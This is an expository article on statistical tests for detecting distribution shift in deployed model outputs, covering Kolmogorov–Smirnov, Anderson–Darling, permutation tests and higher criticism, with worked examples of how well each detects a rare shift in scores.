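# Statistical tests for detecting distribution shift in deployed model outputs

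## The monitoring problem and the statistics it needs

Distribution shift is a change in the probability distribution of a machine learning system's inputs or outputs between evaluation and deployment. Statistical tests compare data from the two periods and raise an alarm when the difference is larger than chance would be likely to produce. Some of these tests are much older than machine learning, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which dates from 1933 and is still in common use. Researchers built the newest ones for language models.

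Deployed models need such tests even after a careful evaluation before release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, give two reasons: controlled testing leaves out much of the variety of real use, and the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. Based on their review of the literature and three expert workshops, they list setting baselines and thresholds as a gap in current practice, and detecting drift as a barrier.

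Measuring a deployed model's accuracy requires true labels, meaning the right answer for each case, and these often come late or never. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) describes the usual performance measures as extremely hard, often impossible, to estimate after deployment. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) points out that a safety classifier (a model that flags harmful text) can fall from 95% to 80% accuracy and produce no error signal until labels arrive.

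The analyst usually has a score for each output: a classifier's confidence, a toxicity rating, or the log-probability that a model assigned to its own text. We treat higher scores as more worrying. The scores collected at evaluation time form the reference sample, and those collected during the deployment period being tested form the deployment sample. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, uses a similar setup for language models, in which each completed interaction (prompt, response and any feedback) yields one score. In the simplest version, the scores follow a distribution F₀ up to some unknown time and a different distribution, F₁, afterwards.

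The reference sample has to stay fixed, because if it were continually updated with new outputs, a slow change would become part of the baseline. Leong freezes the sample before monitoring begins and compares it with a sliding window of the latest 100 or 200 scores.

### Four causes of a changed score distribution

Two sets of scores can differ because the model, its inputs, or the scoring tool changed, or by chance. The right response depends on the cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the general point that responding to a shift requires understanding both its source and its effect on performance.

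"The model" here includes everything between the weights and the user. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that in August 2025 sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a different context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). After a change in load balancing, the share reached 16% at the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the degradation users reported, and the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

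Changed inputs are probably the most common cause. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but their relation to the labels does not. In label shift, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each label does not. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and labels changes but the distribution of inputs does not. Output tests cannot detect concept drift. If the model and the distribution of its inputs are unchanged, the distribution of its outputs is too, so a score computed only from inputs and outputs cannot show that more of the outputs are now wrong.

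Tests also raise alarms when accuracy has not fallen. Leong compared mostly harmful prompts with a benign reference and notes that the alarms therefore measure changes in both the mix of prompts and their wording, and do not measure declining accuracy.

Analysts easily forget that the scoring tool can change, because they treat it as a fixed measure. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that re-scoring the same old text with an updated version of the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity-rating service, changed the ranking of models in the HELM benchmark. Language models that grade other models' outputs, usually called judges, have the same problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three judges score the same set of research proposals. Moving from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 made the scores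 about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient, and moving from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 led to 93% of the proposals receiving the same score.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, offers a fairly clean way to separate a changed judge from a changed system. The current judge re-scores some items from a fixed, human-labeled set at regular intervals. Because the items and labels never change, any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. In Li's experiments, the method attributed an unannounced change in the judge's version to the judge in all 60 runs. The method depends on well-chosen items. Zhang and Yang found that one judge upgrade looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on specially constructed items but only 0.11 stricter on the wider pool, with an interval that included zero.

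The remaining cause is chance, since two samples from the same distribution never match exactly. A significance test addresses only this cause. An alarm makes chance an implausible explanation, but it does not show which of the other three causes is responsible.

### Null hypothesis, level, power and p-value

Dolin and colleagues propose treating monitoring as formal hypothesis testing. The null hypothesis is that reference and deployment scores come from the same distribution. The analyst computes a test statistic, a single number that grows with the difference between the samples, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a critical value fixed beforehand.

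The critical value sets the level, which is the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed. A weekly test at the usual 5% level will produce two or three false alarms a year. When no formula gives the critical value, simulation can provide it. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a monitoring scheme for language models that make decisions, sets its thresholds so that at most 5% of simulated streams without a shift trigger an alarm.

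A test's power is the probability that it raises an alarm when a particular change has occurred, so it varies with the change. The same test may detect nearly every general rise in scores but almost never detect a change in a few outputs. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence of stability unless we know which changes the test could have detected.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the p-value is 0.05 or less. The p-value is not the probability that nothing has changed, which also depends on how common changes are.

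Many of the tests start from the empirical distribution function, which gives, for each value, the fraction of the sample at or below it. Its graph rises in steps from 0 to 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, for instance, is the largest vertical distance between two such graphs.

### From scores to tail probabilities

Toxicity ratings and log-probabilities have quite different distributions, but the same test works for both if we first convert each deployed score to its tail probability u, the share of the reference distribution that scores at least as high. Small values of u are cause for concern. For example, if 2% of the reference distribution has a toxicity of 0.83 or more, a deployed output rated 0.83 gets u = 0.02.

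If nothing has changed, u is uniform between 0 and 1. An output has u at or below 0.02 when it scores in the top 2% of the reference distribution, and an output drawn from that distribution does so 2% of the time. The same reasoning applies to any share t, so P(u ≤ t) = t. Gontscharuk, Landwehr and Finner (2016), in *Goodness of fit tests in terms of local levels*, use the equivalent fact that F₀(X) is uniform when X has the continuous distribution function F₀; with continuous scores, u is 1 − F₀(X). The distribution of u therefore doesn't depend on the original scale, so the same critical values work for every continuous score.

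Uniformity requires the scores to have a continuous distribution. With a judge like Mistral-Small 3.2, 93% of the outputs would share one value of u, so u would be far from uniform. The standard fix is to break ties at random, calculating u as the share of scores strictly above the output's score plus a random fraction of the share equal to it. This makes u uniform again, but it doesn't recover any differences between outputs that received the same score.

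### Seven outputs in a thousand

Suppose that 7 of 1,000 deployed outputs have u at or below 0.001, where the reference distribution puts 1 output in 1,000. The other 993 are spread over the remaining range much as before. This is a rare shift, meaning a change that affects only a small fraction of outputs.

This shift barely changes the mean of u. Six more outputs than expected have moved from ordinary positions, where u averages 0.5, to nearly 0, which lowers the mean by about 6 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.003, from 0.500 to 0.497. But u has a standard deviation of 0.289 when nothing has changed, so the mean of 1,000 values varies by about 0.009 from sample to sample. The fall is a third of that, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.37. A test of the mean at the 5% level has a power of only about 9% against a shift of this kind. Raising the power to 80% would take about 57,000 outputs.

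If a fraction ε of the outputs moves by a distance d, the mean moves by εd. The standard error of the mean is σ/√n for n outputs with standard deviation σ, so detecting the shift requires a very large n when ε is a few in a thousand. Averaging the raw scores instead of u can help if the changed outputs have extremely high scores, though the mean is also noisier when scores have a long upper tail.

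Li found the same dilution when simulating a mild drop in quality within a single topic, on a criterion where the cheap judge could not detect the drop. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, whether the better judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the items. A monitor that tested each topic separately detected it at all three scoring rates.

Counting the outputs beyond a cut-off works far better than averaging, which discards the evidence of a change, provided the analyst knows where to set the cut-off. Suppose she had chosen u ≤ 0.001 before seeing the data. If nothing had changed, the probability of seven or more outputs in that range would be about 8 in 100,000. A rule that raises an alarm at four or more has a level of about 2%, and a power of about 92% if the true rate has risen to 7 in 1,000.

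### Permutation tests and the Bonferroni correction

The count above is based on an exact reference rate of 1 in 1,000. If the analyst has only a reference sample, she can use a permutation test instead. She pools the reference and deployment samples, shuffles their labels many times, and recomputes the test statistic after each shuffle. If b of B shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the original, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

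Suppose the reference sample also holds 1,000 outputs, and one of them is beyond a cut-off chosen in advance, compared with seven in the deployment sample. When the pooled outputs are shuffled, each of the eight extreme outputs has an even chance of being labelled "deployment", and at least seven of them get that label about 3.5% of the time. The p-value is 0.035 instead of 0.00008 because a single extreme output in the reference sample gives a very imprecise estimate of the true rate.

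A permutation test assumes that the pooled outputs are exchangeable when nothing has changed, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution the same. It doesn't require a formula for the distribution of scores. The number of shuffles determines the smallest possible p-value, which is 1/1001 with 1,000 shuffles, as Leong notes of one of his own analyses.

A harder problem is that nobody knows the right cut-off in advance. An analyst who tries many cut-offs and reports the most striking result is more likely to report one that arose by chance. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted level by the number of tests, so each of the twenty runs at 0.25%. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the correction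 holds however the tests depend on one another. The slightly more lenient Šidák correction relies on independence, as Leong points out.

If the analyst searches 1,000 cut-offs, one for each output, the Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value of 0.00008 by 1,000 and gives about 0.08, too large for an alarm at the 5% level. But neighbouring cut-offs count almost the same outputs, so the search has far fewer than 1,000 separate chances of error. A test that took account of this overlap could search the whole tail with a smaller correction.

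### Four convenient assumptions

The uniform distribution of u and the probabilities computed from it rest on four assumptions. Deployed systems violate all of them to some degree.

- The analyst knows the reference distribution. Gontscharuk and colleagues assume an F₀ specified in advance. A monitor with 200 reference scores cannot even locate the point that 1 output in 1,000 exceeds.
- The outputs are independent. Xie argues that deployed language models violate this routinely, since users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed results back into later prompts. The routing at Anthropic was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Seven extreme outputs might then come from one conversation.
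- The inputs follow the same distribution as at evaluation. If risky prompts become twice as common, the upper tail fills up with no change in the model. One response is to reweight the reference sample to match the new inputs.
- The analyst runs one test, once. A team that watches thirty scores and looks every morning has a much higher chance of a false alarm than the level of any single test would suggest.

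## The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and its weakness in the tails, 1933–1952

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks every cut-off at once and needs only one critical value for all of them. Andrey Kolmogorov published the large-sample distribution of its test statistic in 1933, and Nikolai Smirnov published a table of it in 1948. Massey (1951), in *The Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test for Goodness of Fit*, set out the procedure for working statisticians. The test assumes that the outputs are independent and that the analyst knows the reference distribution exactly.

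### The largest gap

For any cut-off t between 0 and 1, let Fₙ(t) be the fraction of the n deployed outputs whose tail probability u is at or below t. If nothing has changed, this fraction should be close to t. The difference Fₙ(t) − t is the gap at t, and a positive gap means that more outputs than expected are at least that extreme. The two versions of the statistic are

- one-sided: KS⁺ = √n × the maximum over t of [Fₙ(t) − t]
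- two-sided: KS = √n × the maximum over t of |Fₙ(t) − t|

A monitor that only looks for an excess of worrying scores can use the one-sided version. The two-sided version also responds to a shortage.

Finding the maximum takes only n subtractions. As t increases, the gap shrinks steadily between outputs and jumps up by 1/n at each output, so the largest positive gap always occurs at an output. If u₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest tail probability, the one-sided statistic is therefore √n times the largest value of i/n − u₍ᵢ₎. For example, five outputs with u = 0.02, 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 give gaps of 0.18, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, so the statistic is √5 × 0.30 = 0.67.

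### Why one critical value works for every reference

Plotting the two distribution functions against u instead of the original scores, say toxicity ratings, stretches and compresses the horizontal axis (and reverses it, since high scores have small u), but doesn't change the vertical distances between the curves. The largest gap is therefore the same on both scales. Since u is uniform when nothing has changed, the statistic's distribution under the null hypothesis depends only on n, so Massey could print one short table for all continuous distributions.

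In large samples, the probability that KS⁺ exceeds c when nothing has changed approaches exp(−2c²). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives c = √(−ln 0.05 / 2) = 1.22, a value that Gontscharuk and colleagues consider accurate for about 40 or more outputs. The two-sided test divides its 5% between two directions, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 and c becomes 1.36.

An exact formula exists for smaller samples. Cui, Li and Liu (2026), in *Crossing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Boundary*, explain it as a count of first crossings. A gap can first reach a given size ε at only a finite number of places, and the probability of a one-sided gap above ε is the sum of the probabilities of these crossings:

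P = (1 − ε)ⁿ + ε Σⱼ C(n, j) (ε + j/n)ʲ⁻¹ (1 − ε − j/n)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j outputs from n, and j runs from 1 to the largest whole number not above n(1 − ε). For 100 outputs and a gap of 0.12, the exact probability is 5.2%, while the large-sample formula gives 5.6%, so using the formula makes the test slightly conservative.

The critical values are not valid if the analyst fits the reference distribution to the same scores she is testing. The fitted curve follows the data, so the gaps between them are too small. Cui and colleagues simulated 2,000 samples of 100 normally distributed values. The test raised a false alarm in 5.1% of the samples when it used the true mean and standard deviation, and in none when it used estimates fitted to each sample. Fitting the curve to a separate evaluation sample causes the opposite error, too many false alarms.

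Coarse scores also make alarms too rare. Massey notes that grouping observations into intervals tends to lower the statistic, and a judge that scores in whole numbers from 1 to 5 groups them this way. Breaking ties at random restores the tabulated significance level.

### One threshold for every position

The gap varies by chance much more in the middle of the distribution than at its ends, because both distribution functions have to start at 0 and finish at 1. The number of outputs with u at or below t has a binomial distribution, with mean nt and standard deviation √(nt(1 − t)). Dividing by n gives the standard deviation of the gap, and multiplying by √n to match the test statistic leaves √(t(1 − t)). This is 0.5 at the median but only 0.03 at t = 0.001.

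The test still compares the scaled gap with 1.22 at every cut-off. With 1,000 outputs, this threshold is a gap of 1.22/√1,000 ≈ 0.039, or about 39 more outputs than expected.

| Cut-off t | Outputs expected at or below t | Outputs needed for an alarm | Threshold, in standard deviations of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 539 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 139 | 4.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 49 | 12.3 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 40 | 38.7 |

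Thirty-nine extra outputs is a far larger surplus relative to an expected count of one than to an expected count of 500. When nothing has changed, the output at the median of a large sample has about a 0.7% chance of triggering the one-sided test. This chance, called the local level, falls towards zero in both tails.

In a sample of 1,000, the 38 most extreme outputs cannot trigger the one-sided test, even if every one of them scores higher than anything in the reference distribution. The i-th smallest u triggers the test only if i/n − u₍ᵢ₎ is above 0.0387. Since u cannot be negative, this difference is at most i/n, which is 0.038 for i = 38. The 39th output can trigger the test only if its u is below 0.0003, which would put all 39 in the top 0.03% of the reference distribution. The two-sided test has a higher critical value, so the 42 most extreme outputs cannot trigger it.

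Increasing the sample size helps only slowly. The number of outputs that cannot trigger an alarm is about 1.22√n, which rises from 38 in a sample of 1,000 to 122 in a sample of 10,000. As a share of the sample, it falls from 3.8% to 1.2%, still well above a few in a thousand.

### The seven outputs again

In the running example, 7 of 1,000 outputs have u at or below 0.001, where one is expected. The gap at that point is 0.007 − 0.001 = 0.006, and the scaled gap is √1,000 × 0.006 = 0.19. The critical value is 1.22, so there is no alarm. Moving all seven to u = 0 would raise the scaled gap only to 0.22.

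A scaled gap of 0.19 is also far too small to stand out from chance variation elsewhere in the distribution. By the formula exp(−2c²), about 93% of samples from an unchanged distribution have a larger gap somewhere, usually near the middle. The statistic for the example will therefore almost certainly come from the 993 ordinary outputs.

If a fraction ε of the outputs moves to the extreme end, the test's power (the probability of an alarm) in large samples is exp(−2c(c − ε√n)), as long as ε√n is below c. With ε = 0.006 and n = 1,000, the probability of an alarm is about 8%, compared with 5% when nothing has changed. Reaching 80% power takes about 36,000 outputs. A test of the mean needs 57,000, but counting the outputs beyond a cut-off chosen in advance gave 92% power with only 1,000.

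One of Massey's worked examples shows a milder version of the same thing. He compared 511 values from a sampling experiment with a theoretical normal distribution. The largest gap was near the middle, where 300 values fell at or below 30.5 and 287.6 were expected. This excess of 12.4 values gave a gap of 0.024, well short of the two-sided critical value of 0.060. In the lower tail, 9 values fell at or below 22.5, twice the expected 4.5. The tail discrepancy was larger relative to chance variation, at 2.1 standard deviations against 1.1 in the middle, but it did not affect the result because the excess of 4.5 values was smaller than the excess of 12.4.

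Later statisticians treat the test's low sensitivity in the tails as its main defect. Weine, McPeek and Abney (2021), in *Application of Equal Local Levels to Improve Q-Q Plot Testing Bands*, blame it for the test's very low power against many reasonable alternatives. Gontscharuk and colleagues point to genome-wide association studies, in which researchers test a very large number of hypotheses and expect only a few real effects. Detecting a rare shift in model outputs poses the same problem.

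### Shifts the test detects well

The test performs much better when many outputs shift slightly. If the scores are normally distributed and all rise by a tenth of a standard deviation, the largest gap is about 0.040, at the middle of the distribution. With 1,000 outputs, the scaled gap is 1.26, and the one-sided test will raise an alarm more often than not. This shift hardly affects the tail, where the expected number of outputs with u at or below 0.001 rises only from 1 to 1.4.

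Massey recommended the test mainly as a replacement for the chi-square test, which sorts observations into bins and compares the count in each bin with the expected count. He calculated that, with 1,000 observations and a 5% level, the two-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has at least a 50% chance of detecting a largest gap of 0.043. The chi-square test could guarantee this only for gaps of 0.083 or more. Massey's figure comes from a lower bound on power that he calls poor, so the real advantage may be greater. But the comparison is in terms of the largest gap, which is always small when a shift affects only a small fraction of outputs.

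### The Anderson–Darling weight

The obvious remedy is to measure each gap against its own chance variation. Anderson and Darling (1952), in *Asymptotic Theory of Certain "Goodness of Fit" Criteria Based on Stochastic Processes*, introduced a weight function ψ(t) that lets the analyst decide how much each position counts. They applied it to two kinds of statistic:

- maximum form: √n × the maximum over t of |Fₙ(t) − t| √ψ(t)
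- integral form: n × the integral over t of [Fₙ(t) − t]² ψ(t)

With ψ(t) = 1 for all t, the maximum form is the ordinary two-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, and the integral form is the older Cramér–von Mises statistic. The weight now associated with Anderson and Darling is ψ(t) = 1/[t(1 − t)]. In the maximum form, it divides the scaled gap by its standard deviation, √(t(1 − t)). In the integral form, it divides the squared gap by the gap's variance.

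The integral form became the standard "Anderson–Darling test", usually written A². Stephens (1979), in *The Anderson-Darling Statistic*, gives a formula that avoids the integral:

A² = −n − (1/n) Σᵢ (2i − 1) [ln u₍ᵢ₎ + ln(1 − u₍ₙ₊₁₋ᵢ₎)]

The logarithm of u₍ᵢ₎ falls without limit as u₍ᵢ₎ approaches zero, which gives extreme outputs more influence. The critical value at the 5% level is 2.49, and Stephens reports that the large-sample distribution is accurate enough for any sample of more than five. Because the statistic squares the gaps, it responds to a shortage of extreme outputs as well as to an excess.

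Even so, the integral form barely helps detect the seven outputs. When nothing has changed, the weighted squared gap averages 1 at every position, so A² averages 1. Six extra outputs at the extreme end add only about 0.2, far less than is needed to trigger an alarm. The increase is small because the integral averages over the whole range, while the discrepancy is large only in a thin strip near zero.

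Liu (2022), in *Reweighted and Circularized Anderson-Darling Tests of Goodness-of-Fit*, reaches a similar conclusion with a more general argument. Neighbouring gaps in the middle of the distribution are strongly correlated, so a single departure there is counted many times in the sum. After accounting for this correlation, Liu finds that A² still emphasises the centre more than the tails. He proposes squaring the weight, to 1/[t(1 − t)]², which gives nearly the same test as one Zhang introduced in 2002.

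The maximum form works much better on the example. At t = 0.001, weighting increases the scaled gap from 0.19 to 0.19/0.0316 = 6.0. In a one-sided version with 1,000 outputs, a weighted gap this large occurs by chance somewhere in the sample about 3% of the time, so the test raises an alarm at the 5% level.

### What the weight costs

Because the overall level stays at 5%, extra sensitivity in the tails means less sensitivity elsewhere. Stephens reviews simulation studies and finds that the integral form, A², is good at detecting changes that push values of u towards 0 or 1, while other statistics based on the empirical distribution function are better at detecting a cluster near 0.5. A model whose outputs had all become more average would produce such a cluster.

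The drawback of the maximum form is easier to calculate. With 1,000 outputs and no shift, the smallest u falls below 0.00005 about 5% of the time, and that one output then produces a weighted gap of about 4.2 or more. The critical value must therefore be at least 4.2 standard deviations at every position, including the median, where the unweighted test required only 2.4. An alarm at the median now takes 67 extra outputs instead of 39. The weighted test would usually miss the general rise of a tenth of a standard deviation, which gives a weighted gap of about 2.5, although the unweighted test detects it more often than not.

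The same calculation shows that a single output causes most false alarms from the maximum form. Samples in which the smallest u is below 0.00003 account for about 2.6 percentage points of the 3% chance of reaching 6.0. One very extreme score can therefore produce as strong an alarm as seven moderately extreme ones.

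## Higher criticism and the limits of detecting rare shifts, 2004

In class notes for a statistics course at Princeton in 1976, John Tukey told the story of a young psychologist who ran 250 significance tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce about 12.5. Tukey suggested testing the whole body of results at once, by asking whether the number of significant results was surprising. He called this second-level test "higher criticism", a term borrowed from Biblical scholarship.

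*Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) turned Tukey's remark into a test for rare shifts. It also proved that, in large samples, the test can detect any rare shift that the best possible test can detect. The paper's setting carries over directly to monitoring, because the tail probability u of a deployed output is a p-value. A thousand deployed outputs therefore give a thousand significance tests, nearly all of them on outputs that have not shifted.

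### From one cut-off to all of them

Tukey's statistic compares the fraction of significant results with the 5% that chance would produce, and divides the difference by its standard deviation:

HC₀.₀₅ = √n × (fraction significant at 5% − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95)

He suggested treating a value of 2 or more as significant. The psychologist's 11 results give −0.43.

Nothing singles out 5% as the right cut-off. Donoho and Jin calculate the same score at every cut-off from 0 up to a limit, usually one half, and take the largest:

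HC* = maximum over i ≤ n/2 of √n × [i/n − u₍ᵢ₎] / √(u₍ᵢ₎(1 − u₍ᵢ₎))

The higher criticism statistic is the maximum form of the Anderson–Darling statistic, made one-sided and limited to the more worrying half of the distribution. The search range also differs. Anderson and Darling took the maximum between two fixed points strictly between 0 and 1. As the sample grows, the evidence of a rare shift moves closer to 0, so a fixed range eventually excludes it.

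The seven extreme outputs in the running example give a standardised excess of about 6.0. This is above the exact one-sided 5% critical value of 4.736 that Gontscharuk and colleagues calculated for a sample of 1,000, so higher criticism raises an alarm. The table compares the number of outputs higher criticism needs to raise an alarm at each cut-off with the number the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs.

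| Cut-off t | Expected at or below t | Needed, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Needed, higher criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 539 | 575 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 139 | 145 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 49 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 40 | 6 |

Higher criticism is more sensitive than the other test for cut-offs below about 0.07 and less sensitive above that. If the true rate beyond 0.001 has risen to 7 in 1,000, at least six outputs will land there about 70% of the time. Six are enough for the test to detect the shift, so its power is at least 70%. If an analyst had chosen that cut-off in advance, the power would be 92%.

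### A model of rare shifts

To find out how small a shift any test could detect, Donoho and Jin used a model with two parameters, one for how rare the change is and one for how large. Unchanged scores follow a standard normal distribution. After the shift, a fraction ε of the scores come from a normal distribution with the same spread but a mean of μ instead of 0. Both quantities depend on the sample size:

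- rarity: ε = n^(−β), with β between 1/2 and 1
- size: μ = √(2r log n), with r between 0 and 1 and log the natural logarithm

The limits on β and r restrict the model to shifts that are hard to detect. When β is above 1/2, the number of changed outputs, n^(1−β), is less than √n, which is too few to detect with the mean or the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. The highest of n unchanged scores is close to √(2 log n) in a large sample. A typical changed output scores below this level when r is below 1, so it does not stand out individually either.

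### The detection boundary

If the analyst knew β and r, the best test would be the likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the data are with and without the shift. Its performance therefore sets the limit for every other test. Using results that Yuri Ingster published in 1997, Donoho and Jin express the limit as a function of β:

- ρ*(β) = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- ρ*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

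The curve ρ*(β) is the detection boundary. When r is above it, the likelihood ratio test's probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed shift both approach zero as the sample grows. When r is below it, the two probabilities add up to nearly 1 for every test, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

Work on language models still refers to this boundary. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) studies whether an audit can detect that a model saw test questions during training. It describes the statistical content of its detection limit as classical, citing Ingster as well as Donoho and Jin, and claims no new boundary.

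In practice nobody knows β or r, and a likelihood ratio test with the wrong values may fail. Maximising the likelihood ratio over all possible values does not help, because the maximum grows without limit even when nothing has changed. Ingster solved this by maximising over a finite but growing list of alternatives, but Donoho and Jin consider the method complex and closely tied to the normal model.

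### Why higher criticism does not need β or r

The argument comes down to finding the cut-off at which changed outputs stand out most. Put the cut-off at a score of √(2q log n), where q can vary. Ignoring factors that grow only like powers of log n, the expected counts beyond it are

- unchanged outputs: n^(1−q)
- changed outputs: n^(1−β) × n^(−(√q−√r)²), for q above r

The chance variation in the first count is about its square root, n^((1−q)/2). Dividing the second count by this gives the expected standardised excess, which is n raised to the power

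(1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)²

If this exponent is positive for some q, the excess grows without limit as the sample grows. The exponent is largest at q = 4r, where it equals r − (β − 1/2). It is positive there when r > β − 1/2, which gives the first part of the boundary.

A cut-off at q = 4r lies at 2μ, twice as far out as the centre of the changed outputs. Most changed outputs fall below it, but unchanged outputs become rare even faster as the cut-off rises, so changed outputs make up a larger share of the outputs beyond 2μ than of those around μ.

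When r is above 1/4, the point 2μ lies beyond √(2 log n). A sample of this size has almost no unchanged outputs beyond √(2 log n), so looking further out gains nothing and the best choice is q = 1. The exponent becomes (1 − β) − (1 − √r)², which is positive exactly when r is above (1 − √(1 − β))², the second part of the boundary.

Higher criticism tries every cut-off, so it includes the best one for any β and r. Searching over cut-offs requires a higher critical value, but this grows only like √(2 log log n), from 2.3 for a million outputs to 2.5 for ten billion. Any positive power of n eventually exceeds it. This allowed Donoho and Jin to prove that higher criticism detects every shift above the boundary with probability approaching 1 as n grows.

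### The boundary at 10,000 outputs

With n = 10,000, log n is 9.21. The formula gives these minimum shifts:

| β | Changed outputs | ρ*(β) | Minimum shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4%, about 40 | 0.100 | 1.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.06%, about 6 | 0.306 | 2.37 |

These changed outputs would be unremarkable individually. After a shift of 1.36 standard deviations, half of them still score below the top 9% of the reference distribution. After a shift of 2.37 standard deviations, half still score below the top 0.9%. An unchanged sample of 10,000 has about 90 outputs in that top 0.9%.

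The boundary describes a limit as n grows, and 10,000 is far from that limit. In the first case, the best cut-off is 2.71 standard deviations above the mean. About 33 unchanged outputs lie beyond it, along with three or four of the 40 changed ones. The expected excess in the count is about 0.6 standard deviations, but an alarm requires about 4.7. A monitor with 10,000 outputs would therefore usually miss a shift exactly on the boundary. If the same 40 outputs moved up by 2.5 standard deviations, the most extreme output alone would trigger an alarm about 65% of the time.

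Donoho and Jin calculated the expected excess for β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, a combination well above the boundary. It is 1.64 at a million observations and only 2.29 at ten billion, below even the large-sample threshold of 2.50. They wrote that such figures raise the question of whether the theory describes practice in small samples, but left the discussion for another occasion. In their simulation, they moved 1,000 of a million scores up by 2.04 standard deviations. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) reports a nearly identical simulation, in which the values of HC* were well separated from those without a shift.

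### Comparison with the single most extreme output

A much simpler test uses only the highest score. It is equivalent to a Bonferroni correction over all the outputs. With 1,000 outputs, it raises an alarm at the 5% level when the smallest u is below about 0.00005.

Its detection boundary comes from comparing the highest unchanged score, which is near √(2 log n), with the highest of the n^(1−β) changed scores, which is near μ + √(2(1 − β) log n). The second is larger when √r + √(1 − β) > 1, or equivalently when r > (1 − √(1 − β))².

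That formula is the second part of the detection boundary, but for the maximum test it applies at every β. So the two tests have the same limit when β is 3/4 or more, which means at most 10 changed outputs in 10,000. For more common changes, the maximum test is weaker. With 40 changed outputs, its boundary is a shift of 1.58 standard deviations, compared with 1.36 for higher criticism. With 100 changed outputs (β = 1/2), its boundary is 1.26, while the boundary for higher criticism falls to zero. In these cases, most of the evidence comes from a moderate surplus of fairly high scores, which the maximum test does not use.

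The running example, with six extra outputs in 1,000, corresponds to β = 0.74, almost exactly where the two boundaries separate. The tests can still behave differently in a sample this small. If the seven extreme outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.001, the smallest is below 0.00005 only about 31% of the time, so the maximum test would usually miss them.

Donoho and Jin found the same weakness in the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the expected share of false positives among the results it flags. Its boundary is the same as the maximum test's. Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of all the p-values, fails completely when β is above 1/2 because the sum includes too much noise from unchanged outputs.

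### Critical values from simulation

Asymptotic theory supplies a formula for the critical value of HC*, but for realistic samples the formula is badly wrong. In their 2015 review, Donoho and Jin compared it with 100,000 simulated samples. For n = 1,000 they found:

| Level | HC*, simulated | HC⁺, simulated | Formula for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.77 | 3.17 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 10.08 | 3.95 | 3.83 |
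| 0.5% | 13.78 | 4.29 | 4.18 |
| 0.1% | 30.27 | 5.03 | 5.00 |

HC⁺ is a variant that leaves out the smallest values of u. Larger samples hardly narrow the gap between the formula and simulation. At n = 125,000 and the 5% level, the formula gives 3.19 and simulation gives 4.75.

Using the formula would cause many false alarms. Gontscharuk and colleagues calculated that, for 1,000 outputs, the probability of a false alarm is 32% at a threshold of 2.5 and 11% at 3.5, so at 3.00 it must be between the two.

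Li and Siegmund (2015), in *Higher criticism*, trace the error to a step in the derivation that treats the gap between the two distribution functions as normally distributed. Near u = 0 the gap depends on a handful of outputs, and such small counts follow a Poisson distribution, which is far from normal. They derive a better approximation by summing, over i, the probability that the i-th smallest u is the last to cross the threshold. With 400 outputs and a threshold of 4.83, it gives a level of 5%, compared with 4.8% in simulation.

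This defect is easy to work around. When nothing has changed, the distribution of HC* depends only on n, so an analyst can simulate it once and reuse the result. It also varies so little with n that a few critical values cover a wide range of sample sizes.

### Most false alarms come from one output

The second defect is harder to avoid. Gontscharuk and colleagues give a formula for how small the i-th smallest u must be to trigger the test on its own. With d as the critical value, it is

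h = [d² + 2i − d√(d² + 4i − 4i²/n)] / [2(d² + n)]

For the most extreme output (i = 1), with n = 1,000 and d = 4.736, h is 0.000041. The probability that at least one of 1,000 unchanged outputs has a p-value below this is 1 − (1 − 0.000041)^1000, or about 4.0%. The most extreme output therefore accounts for about 4 percentage points of the 5% false alarm rate, and the other 999 positions together add about one.

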